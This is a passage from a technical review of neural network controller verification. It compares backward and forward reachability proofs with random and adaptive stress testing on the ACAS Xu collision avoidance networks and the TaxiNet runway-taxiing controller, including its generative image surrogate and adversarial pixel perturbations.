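Reachability analysis requires a mathematical description of the network's possible inputs. If the input comes from a camera, that description must cover every image that could appear in a given state, and no formula provides one. A perception surrogate replaces the camera with a generative network g(s, z), which produces an image from the state s and a few latent variables z. The latent variables represent whatever else affects the image, such as the visibility of a centreline dash.

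Feeding that image to the controller u gives a combined neural network, u(g(s, z)). For TaxiNet, this reduces the input from 128 pixels to four numbers: the offset, the heading error and two latent variables. The verifier then bounds this network's output as before, over each cell and the full range of z. As in the safety definition, z can take a new value at every step. The proof covers only the images the surrogate can produce.

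The surrogate must also suit the verifier. Katz and colleagues first trained a convolutional generator against a second network trained to distinguish its images from real ones. Most verifiers could not handle that architecture, so the team then trained a smaller ReLU network to copy the generator's output. The latent variables in such a generator have no direct physical meaning, so a latent range from −1 to 1 does not correspond to any definite range of lighting. In *Stochastic World Models*, Akinwande and colleagues instead train a surrogate whose latent variables are physical quantities. It reproduces unseen frames more closely than the earlier generators, with up to 130 times fewer parameters.

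### The tools in 2025 and 2026

Progress on the shared benchmarks has been slow. Sasaki and colleagues report that CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach reached essentially the same verdicts in the 2026 competition as in 2025, although JuliaReach became much faster on several problems. None of the benchmark networks has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers.

The results depend heavily on how a tool represents sets. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which can have curved sides, and proved in 33 seconds that a quadrotor reaches its target altitude and stays there. CROWN-Reach, which combines linear bounds for the network with Taylor models for the dynamics, had to split the starting set into 1,024 boxes and took 3,466 seconds. JuliaReach proved this only for starting ranges one-hundredth as wide. No tool solved the spacecraft docking problem, although simulations suggest that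 the controller is safe.

*Closing the Loop* extends branch and bound from single networks to the whole control loop. Its algorithm, CLIPPER, encloses each nonlinear function in the dynamics between two linear ones, so linear bounds can pass through the network and the vehicle over many steps. If the bounds are too loose, CLIPPER splits either a neuron or a state variable, using gradients to estimate which split will help most. It can split a state variable partway through a run as well as at the start. With 96 subproblems in each case, this gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting set.

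Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on discrete-time versions of 12 competition problems. The required property holds in eight of them. CLIPPER certified six of those eight, and no other tool certified either of the remaining two. On the car benchmark, CLIPPER took 79 seconds, compared with 3,941 for OvertPoly, an earlier mixed-integer method. CORA took 13 seconds, probably because CLIPPER reports its sets as axis-aligned boxes, which fit poorly when the reachable set rotates. Neither CLIPPER nor CORA solved the discrete-time quadrotor, although CORA had proved the continuous-time version, which is a different closed-loop system.

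For the braking system, *Stochastic World Models* combines most of these techniques. The procedure first searches for failures, then applies forward analysis with splitting, then symbolic analysis, and finally backward analysis to whatever remains. With the generative surrogate from Cai and colleagues' study, the procedure settled every cell of the grid.

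## Aircraft collision avoidance: random simulation against backward reachability

Bak and Tran ran random simulation and backward reachability analysis on the same ACAS Xu networks, with the same aircraft model and definition of failure. Both methods found collisions. The backward analysis also found them at ownship speeds where 150 million random runs had produced none, although some of that advantage comes from how the random runs were set up.

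### The encounter

An encounter involves the ownship, which is the aircraft carrying ACAS Xu, and a second aircraft called the intruder. Every second, one of the 45 networks receives five numbers: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading relative to the ownship's, and the two speeds. The network has six layers of 50 neurons and scores the five advisories. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3.

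The system chooses a network based on the previous advisory and τ, the number of seconds until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Five previous advisories and nine values of τ make 45 combinations. When both aircraft fly level at the same altitude, τ is always zero, so the system uses only five of the networks.

A run starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, just outside the system's range. The ownship flies at 100 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder at up to 1,200. The run fails if the horizontal distance drops below 500 feet while τ is zero, which counts as a near mid-air collision.

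Bak and Tran assume perfect sensors, instant compliance with advisories and an intruder that flies straight. They also assume that the ownship turns at exactly the advised rate and flies straight when the advisory is "clear of conflict", and that neither aircraft changes speed.

The model also checks for a collision only once a second. Two aircraft closing at 2,400 feet per second, the highest closing speed possible in the model, cross the 1,000-foot-wide unsafe circle in less than half a second, so they could come too close between checks without the run counting as a failure. This affects simulation and proof equally, so it doesn't bias the comparison, but it weakens any proof of safety. Bak and Tran note that standard techniques could cover the time between checks by enlarging the computed sets.

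### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran change the system slightly so that they don't have to bound the network's output. They round the state to a grid before passing it to the network. Every state in a grid box then gets the same advisory, so they only need to run the network once per box. The method works for a network of any size or type, as long as the number of boxes stays manageable.

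The aircraft's motion is also easy to reverse. If the state consists of eight numbers, the positions and velocity components, one second of flight under a given advisory multiplies it by a fixed matrix e^A. Multiplying every state in a flat-sided set by e^(−A) gives the exact set of states one second earlier, so the backward steps add no approximation error.

The algorithm starts from the collisions:

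1. Place the intruder at the origin, flying east, at the moment of collision. Divide all ownship positions within 500 feet, all ownship headings and all speeds of both aircraft into boxes.
2. For each box and each advisory that could have been in force, compute the set of states one second earlier.
3. List the grid boxes that overlap this set. For each advisory that could have come before, run the corresponding network on every listed box, and keep the boxes where it issues the advisory used in step 2.
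4. If a kept box lies entirely beyond 60,760 feet, report a path from a permitted start to a collision. If no box is left, this branch is finished. Otherwise return to step 2 with the states that remain.

Step 3 avoids inverting the network: the algorithm lists the boxes that the aircraft could have come from and tests each one.

The first grid used steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. Four boxes cover the collision circle, 11 cover the ownship's speeds, 12 the intruder's speeds and 240 the ownship's headings. With five possible previous advisories and two cases for the vertical motion (level flight or τ counting down), this gives

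4 × 11 × 12 × 240 × 5 × 2 = 1,267,200

sets of collision states to trace back. Each is independent of the others, so the work divides easily among processors.

A path found this way is a failure of the rounded system, but the original networks might behave differently. So the procedure picks a witness, a starting state well inside the set that leads to the collision, and simulates forward from it without rounding. If the original system also collides, the witness is a genuine counterexample. If it doesn't, the procedure halves the grid step for position, speed or heading, taking each in turn, and tries again. Many verifiers use this kind of refinement loop.

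### What the theorems guarantee

By the soundness theorem, the rounded system is safe if the algorithm finds no path from any of the collision sets. Suppose the rounded system had a failing run s₁, s₂, …, sₙ. The last state lies in one of the collision sets, because together they cover every collision. The state before it lies in the computed set of earlier states, and the network must have issued the advisory that leads to the last state, so the algorithm keeps the box containing that earlier state. The same reasoning applies at each earlier step until the algorithm reaches s₁ and reports a path, which contradicts the assumption that it found none.

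By the completeness theorem, repeated halving ends in either a proof that the rounded system is safe or a failing run of the original system. The main argument covers failures that survive small changes. Suppose all the starting states in a small ball receive the same sequence of advisories and end in a collision. Each second of flight is an invertible linear map, so the ball reaches the unsafe set as a region with nonzero volume. A fine enough grid has a box entirely inside that region, and tracing the box back gives a failing starting state in the ball. For failures without this margin, the argument relies on the finite precision of computer arithmetic and could require an impractically fine grid.

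"Complete" has a narrower meaning here than for verifiers that eventually certify every safe system. The procedure stops as soon as it proves the rounded system safe, even if the original networks have a failing run that the rounding removed. For the original networks, it can only return "falsified" or "inconclusive".

A proof would apply directly to an aircraft that flew with the rounding step installed. Bak and Tran suggest this as a route to certification, though it would usually make performance slightly worse. Such a controller would behave like a large lookup table.

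### What each method found

On a server with 128 virtual processors, the backward analysis usually found a path to a collision within a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed these paths with the original networks, the aircraft collided. The controller is therefore unsafe even under ideal conditions.

For comparison, they ran batches of 1.5 million random simulations, the number used in an earlier evaluation of the networks. Starting distances ranged from 60,760 to 63,160 feet, and directions, headings and speeds were drawn uniformly from their full ranges. They ran 100 batches in level flight and another 100 with changing vertical separation, in which τ counted down from between 25 and 160 seconds. Batches averaged 17.07 failures in level flight and 0.07 with changing vertical separation.

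If a batch contains m failures on average, the chance that it contains none is about e^(−m). The results then look like this:

| | Level flight | Changing vertical separation |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in 150 million random runs | about 1,707 | about 7 |
| Failure rate | 1 in 88,000 | 1 in 21 million |
| Chance that one batch finds no failure | 1 in 26 million | 93 per cent |
| Fastest ownship in a random failure | 452.3 ft/s | 343.0 ft/s |
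| Fastest ownship in a reported backward-analysis failure | 881.6 ft/s | 964.1 ft/s |

In level flight, a single batch of simulations would almost certainly have shown that the system was unsafe. With changing separation, a single batch would most likely have found no failures, and it would take about 64 million runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one.

Timing explains much of the difference. In level flight, a run fails if the aircraft are too close at any check. With changing separation, it fails only if they are too close at the second when τ reaches zero. At a closing speed of 1,000 feet per second, the intruder spends about one second in the unsafe circle, while τ can start anywhere in a range of 135 seconds, so timing alone would make failures more than a hundred times rarer.

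The random failures also came from a narrow range of speeds. In level flight, the intruder averaged 997.8 feet per second and the ownship 133.4, although Bak and Tran describe these failures as having a slow intruder and a fast ownship. None of the roughly 1,707 failures had an ownship faster than 452.3 feet per second. Failures above that speed were too rare for uniform sampling to find in 150 million runs, but the backward analysis found one at 881.6.

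The corresponding claim about slow intruders is less secure. Bak and Tran report that the lowest intruder speed in any level-flight failure found by random simulation was 927.6 feet per second, compared with 390.1 in a failure found by the backward analysis. But they also report a standard deviation of 147.5 for the intruder speeds in the random simulation failures. Speeds between 927.6 and 1,200 with a mean of 997.8 can't have a standard deviation above about 119, so at least one of the figures must be wrong.

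### Collisions that the advisories cause

The most worrying counterexample is a tail chase. The intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second, and the ownship, flying at 114, is already moving away from the intruder's path. Bak and Tran's published starting state implies that the aircraft would pass about 4,300 feet apart if neither turned. The system reports no conflict for seven seconds, then orders a weak right turn when the intruder is 54,540 feet away. It keeps ordering weak and strong right turns until the aircraft are 254 feet apart.

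Bak and Tran see a weakness in a common safety measure, which compares the number of near mid-air collisions with and without the system over many simulations. A system can do well on this measure by preventing many collisions while causing a few new ones.

In another case, the ownship flies at 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113. The system orders a right turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the aircraft still come within 309 feet of each other 56 seconds later. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might help by letting the system act sooner, but there was already enough time. In their model, a strong left turn for ten seconds from the printed starting state, followed by straight flight, would have kept the aircraft about 1,600 feet apart, but the networks did not issue those advisories.

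The slow-intruder case lasts 159 seconds and involves more ordinary speeds, about 66 knots for the ownship and 231 for the intruder. At step 142 the intruder passes directly behind the ownship, and its measured direction jumps from −180 to +180 degrees. These angles describe the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input range. The advisory switches from weak left to strong right at that moment, and Bak and Tran think the jump likely caused the collision.

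### The proof for a fast ownship

Many of the failures involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran restricted the ownship to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The intruder could still fly at any speed up to 1,200. With a grid of 250 feet, 50 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, the algorithm traced back 3.7 million collision sets in about 32 minutes and found no path from a permitted start. This proves that, at those speeds, the rounded system is safe at each once-a-second check. The result for the original networks at those speeds remains inconclusive.

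The proof failed at slightly lower speeds. For an ownship at 950 to 1,000 feet per second, the rounded system was safe in level flight but not when vertical separation changed. Refining the grid uncovered a failure of the original networks with the ownship at 964.1 feet per second and the intruder at 1,198.4. When τ reached zero, the aircraft were 498.5 feet apart, 1.5 feet inside the 500-foot limit. A random search would have to choose the speeds, directions and timing very precisely to find this run.

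### Forward proofs on the same and similar networks

Other researchers have proved safety by working forwards, but for more limited sets of encounters. In *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues used star sets on the five level-flight networks of ACAS Xu. They chose ten scenarios, including a head-on approach, tail chases and intruders closing from either side. Each scenario fixes the speeds and headings of both aircraft, but the ownship can start anywhere in a rectangle 10,000 feet long and 400 feet wide.

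When an aircraft's position is uncertain, different parts of the set of possible positions can receive different advisories. The verifier has to split the set and record which part received which advisory, because the advisory determines which network is used next. If it combined every set with every possible advisory, it would soon be following many pairs that can't occur. In an example from Manzanas Lopez and colleagues with two possible advisories per set at each step, tracking which advisory belongs to which set reduces the number of sets after ten steps from 781,250 to 512.

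Two tools, NNV and nnenum, proved all ten scenarios safe. NNV took about 39 hours per scenario on average, and nnenum took 172 seconds. One reason for the difference is that NNV divides the starting rectangle in advance, while nnenum divides it only when necessary. NNV also passes the nonlinear flight equations to the reachability tool CORA, whereas nnenum uses simulations inside each set to build a local linear approximation. nnenum's approach is faster, but it is less rigorous unless the approximation error is bounded.

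The two programs didn't simulate exactly the same system. In 1,000 random runs of one tail chase, the ownship positions they computed differed by up to 1,100 feet, apparently because small numerical differences changed an advisory. Both programs classified the scenario as safe, but the gap shows how sensitive a controller with discrete advisories can be to such differences.

These proofs do not contradict the collisions that Bak and Tran found. The scenarios use single values for speed and heading, so they cover almost none of the full range of encounters. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues also let the networks act every two seconds instead of every second, so the closed loop is slightly different.

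In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) covered all starting positions and headings, but for a simpler system, HorizontalCAS. This open-source imitation of early ACAS Xu has 40 networks, each with five layers of 25 neurons. The ownship flies at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185. Julian and Kochenderfer divided the states into 74.1 million cells and used the network verifier ReluVal to find every advisory possible in each cell. This took 14.8 billion queries and 227 CPU-hours.

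They then worked forwards in time to mark the reachable cells, starting from every cell with τ at 80 seconds and adding new intruders at the edge of the sensing range at every step. The marked set stopped changing 115 seconds after τ reached zero, and none of its cells came closer than 1,046 feet to the ownship once vertical separation was lost. This proof covers the actual networks without rounding and has no time limit, but it assumes exact turn rates and an intruder that flies straight.

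Julian and Kochenderfer could not prove safety when both aircraft flew at the same speed. The over-approximation let the intruder move closer at each step than it really could, until the computed set included a collision.

Bak and Tran compared their method with this proof by analysing the larger ACAS Xu networks at the same two speeds. They found the rounded system safe in 60.6 seconds on 128 virtual processors, which is up to 2.2 processor-hours. The earlier proof took 227 CPU-hours, so the difference in processor time is about a hundredfold. Comparing 227 CPU-hours directly with 60.6 seconds gives a speed-up of more than 13,000 times, but ignores the number of processors. The two proofs also cover different networks, one with rounding and one without.

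Irfan, Julian and colleagues applied the forward method to 50 networks trained on a prototype for small drones, again at fixed speeds, in *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*. With 6.86 million cells, they could not rule out a collision, but with 34.6 million they proved a separation of 1,000 feet, so the collisions in the coarser analysis were false alarms. The finer analysis could guarantee only 781 feet for the lookup table the networks were trained on.

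| Proof | Networks | Ownship / intruder speed (ft/s) | Starting positions | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bak and Tran | 45, ACAS Xu with rounding | 1,000–1,200 / 0–1,200 | All outside sensing range | 32 minutes on 128 virtual processors |
| Manzanas Lopez and colleagues | 5, ACAS Xu | One pair per scenario | One rectangle per scenario | 172 seconds or 39 hours per scenario |
| Julian and Kochenderfer | 40, HorizontalCAS | 200 / 185 | All at τ = 80, then new arrivals | 227 CPU-hours for the network queries |
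| Irfan and colleagues | 50, small-drone prototype | 186 / 142 | All at τ = 100, then new arrivals | About 4 hours per network for the queries |

### How strong was the random search?

Bak and Tran kept more conditions fixed than most comparisons do. Simulation and backward analysis used the same networks, flight model, speed ranges and unsafe set, and the simulations left out sensor noise to match the proof. But they did not give the two methods the same computing budget or report how long the simulations took.

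According to their figures, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues could have run about 520,000 simulations in the 172 seconds that nnenum needed for a scenario, or about 3,000 per second. At that speed, random simulation would find its first level-flight collision in about half a minute on average, which is no slower than the backward analysis on its large server. With changing vertical separation, finding the first collision would take about two hours. These times are rough estimates because the hardware and simulation code differed. They still suggest that the backward method's advantage is in finding rare failures and providing proof, rather than in showing that the system can fail at all.

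The two methods also covered different ranges of ownship speed. The failure at 964.1 feet per second came from an analysis restricted to speeds between 950 and 1,000. The random simulations covered speeds from 100 to 1,200, so fewer than one in 20 fell within the narrower band. Running all 150 million simulations within that band would have been a fairer test of whether sampling could find such a failure.

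Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, show how much it matters to restrict the starting variables. They defined eight tests on the same networks, each sampling some starting variables and fixing the others, and ran a million simulations of each test. The table's column headings give the failure rates as percentages, but its caption describes them as collisions per million. Only percentages make sense, because the table lists a value of 0.0008 and a million runs can't produce a fraction of a collision.

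When they sampled all the variables in level flight, 8 runs in a million failed, which is consistent with the 11 per million that Bak and Tran found. When they sampled only the two speeds and fixed the positions and headings, 5,963 in a million failed. When they fixed the ownship's speed at 109 feet per second and the intruder's at 695, and sampled only the intruder's heading, 2,258 runs failed. These failures are further reason to doubt that random failures require an intruder speed of at least 927.6.

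Failures are therefore rare overall but common in some parts of the range, so guided search should help.

With changing vertical separation, even the restricted tests rarely produced a collision. Six of the eight produced none in a million runs, and the other two produced three and five. Sheikhi and Bak also tried intruders that turn at a constant rate. In level flight with all variables sampled, this raised the failure rate to between 0.04 and 0.06 per cent, at least 50 times the rate for a straight-flying intruder.

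Neither Bak and Tran nor Sheikhi and Bak ran a guided search. Under the ideal assumptions, nothing random happens after the start, so the initial values of the five network inputs and τ determine the whole run. An optimiser could adjust these six values to reduce the smallest distance between the aircraft. That distance would jump wherever a small change in the starting values altered an advisory, so the search could still get stuck. But it would be a stronger baseline than uniform sampling, and without it the study can't show how much a good search would have missed.

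### Guided search on the table-based system

Experiments on a related system suggest how much guiding the search can help. Lee and colleagues applied adaptive stress testing (AST) to a prototype of ACAS Xa, the version for large crewed aircraft. ACAS Xa uses lookup tables rather than neural networks, and tells pilots to climb or descend rather than turn. Both aircraft carried the system. Pilots took five seconds to respond to a first advisory and three seconds for later ones, and the search controlled how the pilots flew when no advisory applied.

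Adaptive stress testing found a near mid-air collision in 18 of 100 encounters drawn from a model of US air traffic. Random simulation with the same computing time found none. In one typical failure, the aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting, so the advised climb began from below the other aircraft. Other failures needed sudden manoeuvres that Lee and colleagues consider very unlikely in practice.

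With three aircraft, AST found failures in 25 of 100 encounters. Some exposed a flaw in how the aircraft coordinate. They exchange messages in pairs to decide which one climbs and which descends, and in rare cases all three received conflicting messages. The system then directed all three to follow the same vertical rate, which did not separate them. The developers already knew of the problem and were working on it.

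These results show that uniform sampling can find no failures in a collision avoidance system where guided search finds many. They don't carry over directly to the ACAS Xu networks, because AST could choose a new disturbance at each of up to 50 steps, whereas the ideal ACAS Xu encounter has no disturbances.

Guided search also has limits. In *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues looked for encounters in which ACAS X fails but its predecessor, TCAS, does not. Their search runs both systems side by side and rewards a collision under ACAS X and a wide miss under TCAS. It covered 2,700 encounters, at three hours each on a single processor, and kept the ten best runs from each. Only 28 of those 27,000 runs, from ten encounters, were failures of ACAS X alone. When they reversed the roles, they found 39 runs, from 22 encounters,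 in which TCAS failed and ACAS X did not.

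## The taxiing controller: stress testing against verification with generated images

TaxiNet is harder to compare across methods than ACAS Xu, because its input is an image and the two main studies allowed different images. Adaptive stress testing steered the simulated aircraft off the runway by changing each pixel by less than 3 per cent of the brightness range. Verification of essentially the same network proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from many starting states and settles near the centreline. The two results are consistent because the proof does not cover the failing run.

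### The network and its ordinary performance

The camera on the right wing takes one picture a second. Julian and colleagues crop out the sky and the aircraft's nose, convert the rest to a 128-by-256 greyscale image and divide it into 128 squares. They average the 16 brightest pixels in each square, which keeps the painted lines visible in the final 8-by-16 image. They then shift all the values to a mean of 0.5, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). This makes the network less sensitive to lighting.

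The network is tiny, with 32 ReLUs in three hidden layers. It estimates the offset d from the centreline in metres and the heading error θ in degrees. A proportional law turns the estimates into a rudder command:

r = 0.015·d + 0.008·θ.

One metre of offset therefore counts as much as 1.9 degrees of heading error. A run fails if the aircraft is more than 10 metres from the centreline.

The controller did not fail in ordinary simulation. Julian and colleagues ran 100 simulations in each of four cloud conditions, at random times between 9 am and 3 pm. The aircraft started up to 5 metres off the centreline and pointed up to 20 degrees away from it. After 20 seconds, it was never more than 1.02 metres off the centreline, and its heading error was always below 2 degrees. By the 3/n rule, 400 runs without a failure put the failure rate below about 0.75 per cent, but only for these conditions. Real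 taxiways also have skid marks, puddles and spots of paint, so Julian and colleagues then disturbed the images.

### A network verifier inside the search

An image disturbance consists of 128 numbers, far too many for tree search to explore at every step, so Julian and colleagues reduce them to one. The search chooses only a limit δ on the change to any pixel and whether to push the rudder command up or down. Marabou, a neural network verifier, then finds the pixel changes within that limit that push the command furthest in that direction.

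Marabou answers yes-or-no questions. Given an image and a limit δ, it can determine whether some permitted change raises the command by at least ε. If so, it returns an example, and if not, it proves that none exists. Julian and colleagues find the largest possible ε as follows:

1. Choose an interval that must contain the largest ε.
2. Place ten evenly spaced values inside it and run a query for each one in parallel.
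3. Move the lower end of the interval up to the largest value that got a yes, and the upper end down to the smallest that got a no.
4. Repeat until the interval is narrower than 0.003.

Each round shrinks the interval to an eleventh of its width, so an initial width of 1 takes three rounds.

The stress test therefore includes a formal proof that, at every step, the disturbance is the worst possible for that image and δ, up to the small tolerance. The proof does not extend to the whole run, because the largest push now may not be the best way to reach the edge later. The tree search chooses the order of the pushes.

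To see how much Marabou contributed, Julian and colleagues replaced it with random sampling. At each step, the program tried 5,000 random pixel changes and kept the one that moved the command most. This took about as long as the Marabou queries. With δ at 0.035, where Marabou's changes cause a failure, the random changes never took the aircraft more than 5 metres from the centreline.

A rough calculation shows why random changes are so weak. Suppose the command depended linearly on the pixels, with weights of equal size. The worst change moves all 128 pixels by δ, each pushing the command in the same direction. In a random change, most of the pixels' effects cancel. If each pixel's change is uniform between −δ and δ, the largest effect among 5,000 samples is only about a fifth of the worst case.

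### Where failures begin

In the main experiments, the search had two options at each step, a full push up or a full push down. It started from a single state near the centre of the runway.

| Largest pixel change δ | Failure found | Steps to failure | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | No | – | – |
| 0.027 | No | – | – |
| 0.028 | Yes | 26 | −125.8 |
| 0.029 | Yes | 24 | −123.0 |
| 0.035 | Yes | 21 | −147.9 |
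| 0.040 | Yes | 11 | −98.1 |

On the usual scale of 256 grey levels, 0.028 is about seven levels. The search found a failure at 0.028 but none at 0.027. The second result is weaker evidence, since the search may have missed a failure.

Further experiments show that the search can miss a known failure. With δ at 0.035, Julian and colleagues also gave the search three, four and six options per step. Each list still included the two full pushes, so the 21-step failure remained available. The search instead returned failures of 35, 35 and 46 steps, with log-likelihoods of −215.9, −213.9 and −249.5, all worse than the −147.9 it had already achieved. They explain that the additional options are weak disturbances, which seldom lead to failure and so make the search harder. Because the search missed a better run that was known to exist, it could also have missed a failure at 0.027.

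Deep Q-learning worked better than tree search with the longer lists, but worse with two options. With six options, it found a 27-step failure with a log-likelihood of −166.7. It needed 24 to 36 hours of computing, compared with one to six hours for tree search.

Julian and colleagues assume that δ follows a normal distribution with mean zero, and their published scores match a standard deviation of 0.01. The failing run requires a disturbance of 0.028, or 2.8 standard deviations, at each of its 26 steps, which is extremely unlikely under the assumed noise. But the noise model treats the disturbances as independent from one second to the next, while a dirty lens would affect every image similarly, so the model may understate how likely such a run is.

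The scores also do not give a firm ranking of runs with different lengths, because they are probability densities and their values depend on the unit in which δ is measured. In the table, the 11-step failure at 0.040 is the most likely. The published scores are consistent with measuring δ in standard deviations. Measuring it in brightness instead adds log 100, or about 4.6, for every step. The 26-step failure at 0.028 then scores about −6 and the 11-step failure about −47, which reverses their order.

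### A swing across the centreline

At δ = 0.040, changing the command in the same direction at every step is enough to take the aircraft off the left side of the runway. At δ = 0.035 this is not enough, but the search found a sequence of changes that makes the aircraft drift right, then turn sharply left, cross the centreline and leave the runway. Julian and colleagues published values for eight moments from this run. In the table, positive numbers mean left, and the last column divides the change in command by 0.015 to show the position error that would have the same effect.

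| Time (s) | Offset (m) | Heading error (degrees) | Change in rudder command | Equivalent position error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.74 | −0.10 | 0.180 | 12.0 |
| 4 | −0.41 | −5.80 | −0.104 | 6.9 |
| 8 | −3.51 | −9.78 | −0.071 | 4.7 |
| 12 | −4.70 | 6.58 | 0.163 | 10.9 |
| 14 | −3.88 | 13.67 | 0.195 | 13.0 |
| 15 | −2.55 | 19.92 | 0.188 | 12.5 |
| 18 | 2.76 | 24.44 | 0.201 | 13.4 |
| 20 | 6.21 | 23.75 | 0.454 | 30.3 |

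Changing each pixel by at most 3.5 per cent of the brightness range can affect the steering as much as misjudging the position by 12 metres, which is more than the distance from the centreline to the edge.

The steering law explains why the swing helps. An aircraft 10 metres from the centreline and parallel to it gets a correcting command of 0.15. A steady push in one direction has to overcome that correction all the way to the edge, and the available push varies in strength from image to image. Starting the left turn from 4.7 metres on the right gives the aircraft time to build up a heading error of 24 degrees. It then moves sideways at about 2 metres per second and reaches the edge before the controller can turn it back. With six options per step, the search found a longer version of the same manoeuvre, in which the aircraft swings back and forth.

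The run also led Julian and colleagues to suspect that the network is easier to mislead when the aircraft crosses the centreline in a gap between two painted dashes, as it did here. They note that the changes in command at 14 and 15 seconds are much greater than the earlier ones. That is true of the changes at 4 and 8 seconds, but the one at the very start is nearly as large, so the comparison is weak evidence. More convincing evidence comes from a follow-up experiment in which they replayed the same disturbance policy from different points along the runway. The runs that crossed between dashes reached the edge, and the others stayed on the runway.

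Julian and colleagues also reconstructed what the full-size camera images might have looked like. In the reconstructions, the lines at the runway's edge are so dark they are hard to see, which suggests that the network relies on them too. But many full-size images shrink to the same 128 values, so each reconstruction shows only one possible form of the disturbance.

### A proof over generated images

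Katz and colleagues asked whether the aircraft stays on the runway for every image in a defined set. They presented the study at a conference in 2021 and published it in a journal in 2022. In *CS236G_VerifyGAN*, the study's code repository, Katz, Corso and Strong describe two collections of X-Plane images. The control network was trained on 51,463 images taken on snaking runs down the whole runway. The generator, which replaces the camera, was trained on 10,000 images taken at random places in a "clean 200 meter stretch".

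The generator does not take the distance along the runway as an input, so its two latent variables have to account for where the dashes appear. Because these variables can change freely between control steps, the dashes can move in ways that are impossible on a real runway. This makes the proof stricter than it needs to be.

The version of the generator that the verifier analysed has four hidden layers of 256 units each, or 32 times as many hidden units as the controller, so much of the difficulty of the verification comes from the generator that replaces the camera. The joined network is still used to test verifiers. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), tools have to prove that its output stays close to a set of simple linear models, which is an open-loop property.

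The aircraft's motion is much simpler than in X-Plane. Akinwande and colleagues restate it as two updates every 0.05 seconds:

p′ = p + 0.25·sin θ
θ′ = θ + 0.05·tan φ

Here p is the offset, θ is the heading error and φ is the steering angle. Once a second, the controller uses the network's estimates p̂ and θ̂ to set φ = −0.74·p̂ − 0.44·θ̂, and holds that angle until the next image. The constants in this law make sense if both angles are in degrees, but the update of θ uses the heading in radians.

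The grid covers offsets up to 11 metres and heading errors up to 30 degrees on either side, so each of its 16,384 cells is about 17 centimetres by 0.47 degrees. A mixed-integer program bounds the steering angle in each cell, and backward marking then labels each cell as certified or inconclusive.

Some of the inconclusive cells must contain real failures that are not caused by the network. In a simple simulation of the two equations, an aircraft pointing 30 degrees outwards runs off the edge from any offset beyond about 7.5 metres, even with perfect estimates and continuously updated steering. Other inconclusive cells may be false alarms.

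Katz and colleagues also computed the set of states the aircraft could reach over time from any state within 10 metres and 10 degrees of the centreline. After 16 seconds, this set had shrunk to a fixed region near the centreline, which proves that the aircraft gets there and stays there. When Cai and colleagues reran the method, the set took 22 seconds to settle, and their own, tighter analysis ended with a smaller region.

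A calculation without the camera gives a similar time. For small angles and perfect estimates, the two equations and the steering law combine into

p̈ = −0.065·p − 0.44·ṗ,

where the dots are rates of change. The solutions shrink roughly as e^(−0.22t), which is about 3 per cent after 16 seconds. An aircraft that starts 10 metres out and parallel to the centreline would be about 30 centimetres away by then. The size of the final region in the proof must therefore come mostly from errors in the estimates and from over-approximation.

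The aircraft can leave the runway before it converges. If it starts 10 metres out and pointing 10 degrees outwards, it crosses the edge before it turns back, however good its estimates are. Only the backward analysis shows which starting states avoid this.

### How much the generator covers

A generator can produce images that the camera would never take, or fail to produce images that it would take. Missing images are more dangerous for a safety proof because they can hide a real failure, whereas unrealistic images can at worst cause a false alarm. Katz and colleagues therefore measured the generator's recall, or how well it can reproduce the real images.

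The code in Katz and colleagues' repository computes recall for different sample sizes and for different values of a number k. The standard measure with these settings works as follows:

1. Generate n images, and treat each as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel.
2. Draw a ball around each generated image that reaches to its k-th nearest generated neighbour.
3. Count a real image as covered if it lies inside at least one ball.
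4. Divide the number of covered images by the total number of real images.

A larger k makes the balls bigger, which raises recall even if the generator hasn't improved. A recall figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing k and n.

Even a high recall would leave two gaps in the argument. First, a small share of real images could remain uncovered, and a failure may depend on those images. Second, the proof requires the right images to be generated at the right positions, but the repository's example passes only the images to the recall function, without their offsets and headings. A real image could then count as covered because it resembles an image generated for a different position.

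Akinwande and colleagues compared the generator's images with real ones at matching positions. With both latent variables set to zero, the root mean square error was 0.041 per pixel, even though the generator had learned indirectly from those same real images. Some of this error is ordinary variation, such as the position of a dash, that other latent values might reproduce. Their own newer surrogate had an error of 0.032.

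If no pixel changes by more than 0.028, the root mean square change is also at most 0.028, so the disturbed images in the stress test were closer to the X-Plane originals than the generator's images typically are at zero latent values. But closeness in pixels is a poor guide to the effect on the steering, because Marabou picks the changes that mislead the network most, while the generator's errors are not chosen to mislead it.

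The range of the latent variables also affects what the proof covers. After their first results led them to images with visible artefacts, Katz and colleagues cut the range from between −1 and 1 to between −0.8 and 0.8, which removes 36 per cent of the square of latent values. Removing unrealistic images is reasonable, since they can cause false alarms, but choosing a smaller range after seeing results also weakens the theorem. The proof no longer covers any realistic images that need latent values outside the new range. Measuring recall again over the smaller range would show how much coverage was lost.

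### Why the failure and the guarantee can both be right

The stress test shows that some sequence of images in one set leads off the runway. The proof shows that no sequence in another set does, given its own model of the aircraft. The studies differ in several ways at once:

| | Stress test (Julian and colleagues) | Verification (Katz and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Images | X-Plane images with each pixel changed by up to δ | All images the generator makes with latent values between −0.8 and 0.8 |
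| What varies | Brightness of single pixels, chosen to mislead the network | The look of the scene, such as the position of dashes |
| Dynamics | X-Plane 11 flight simulator | Two equations at constant speed |
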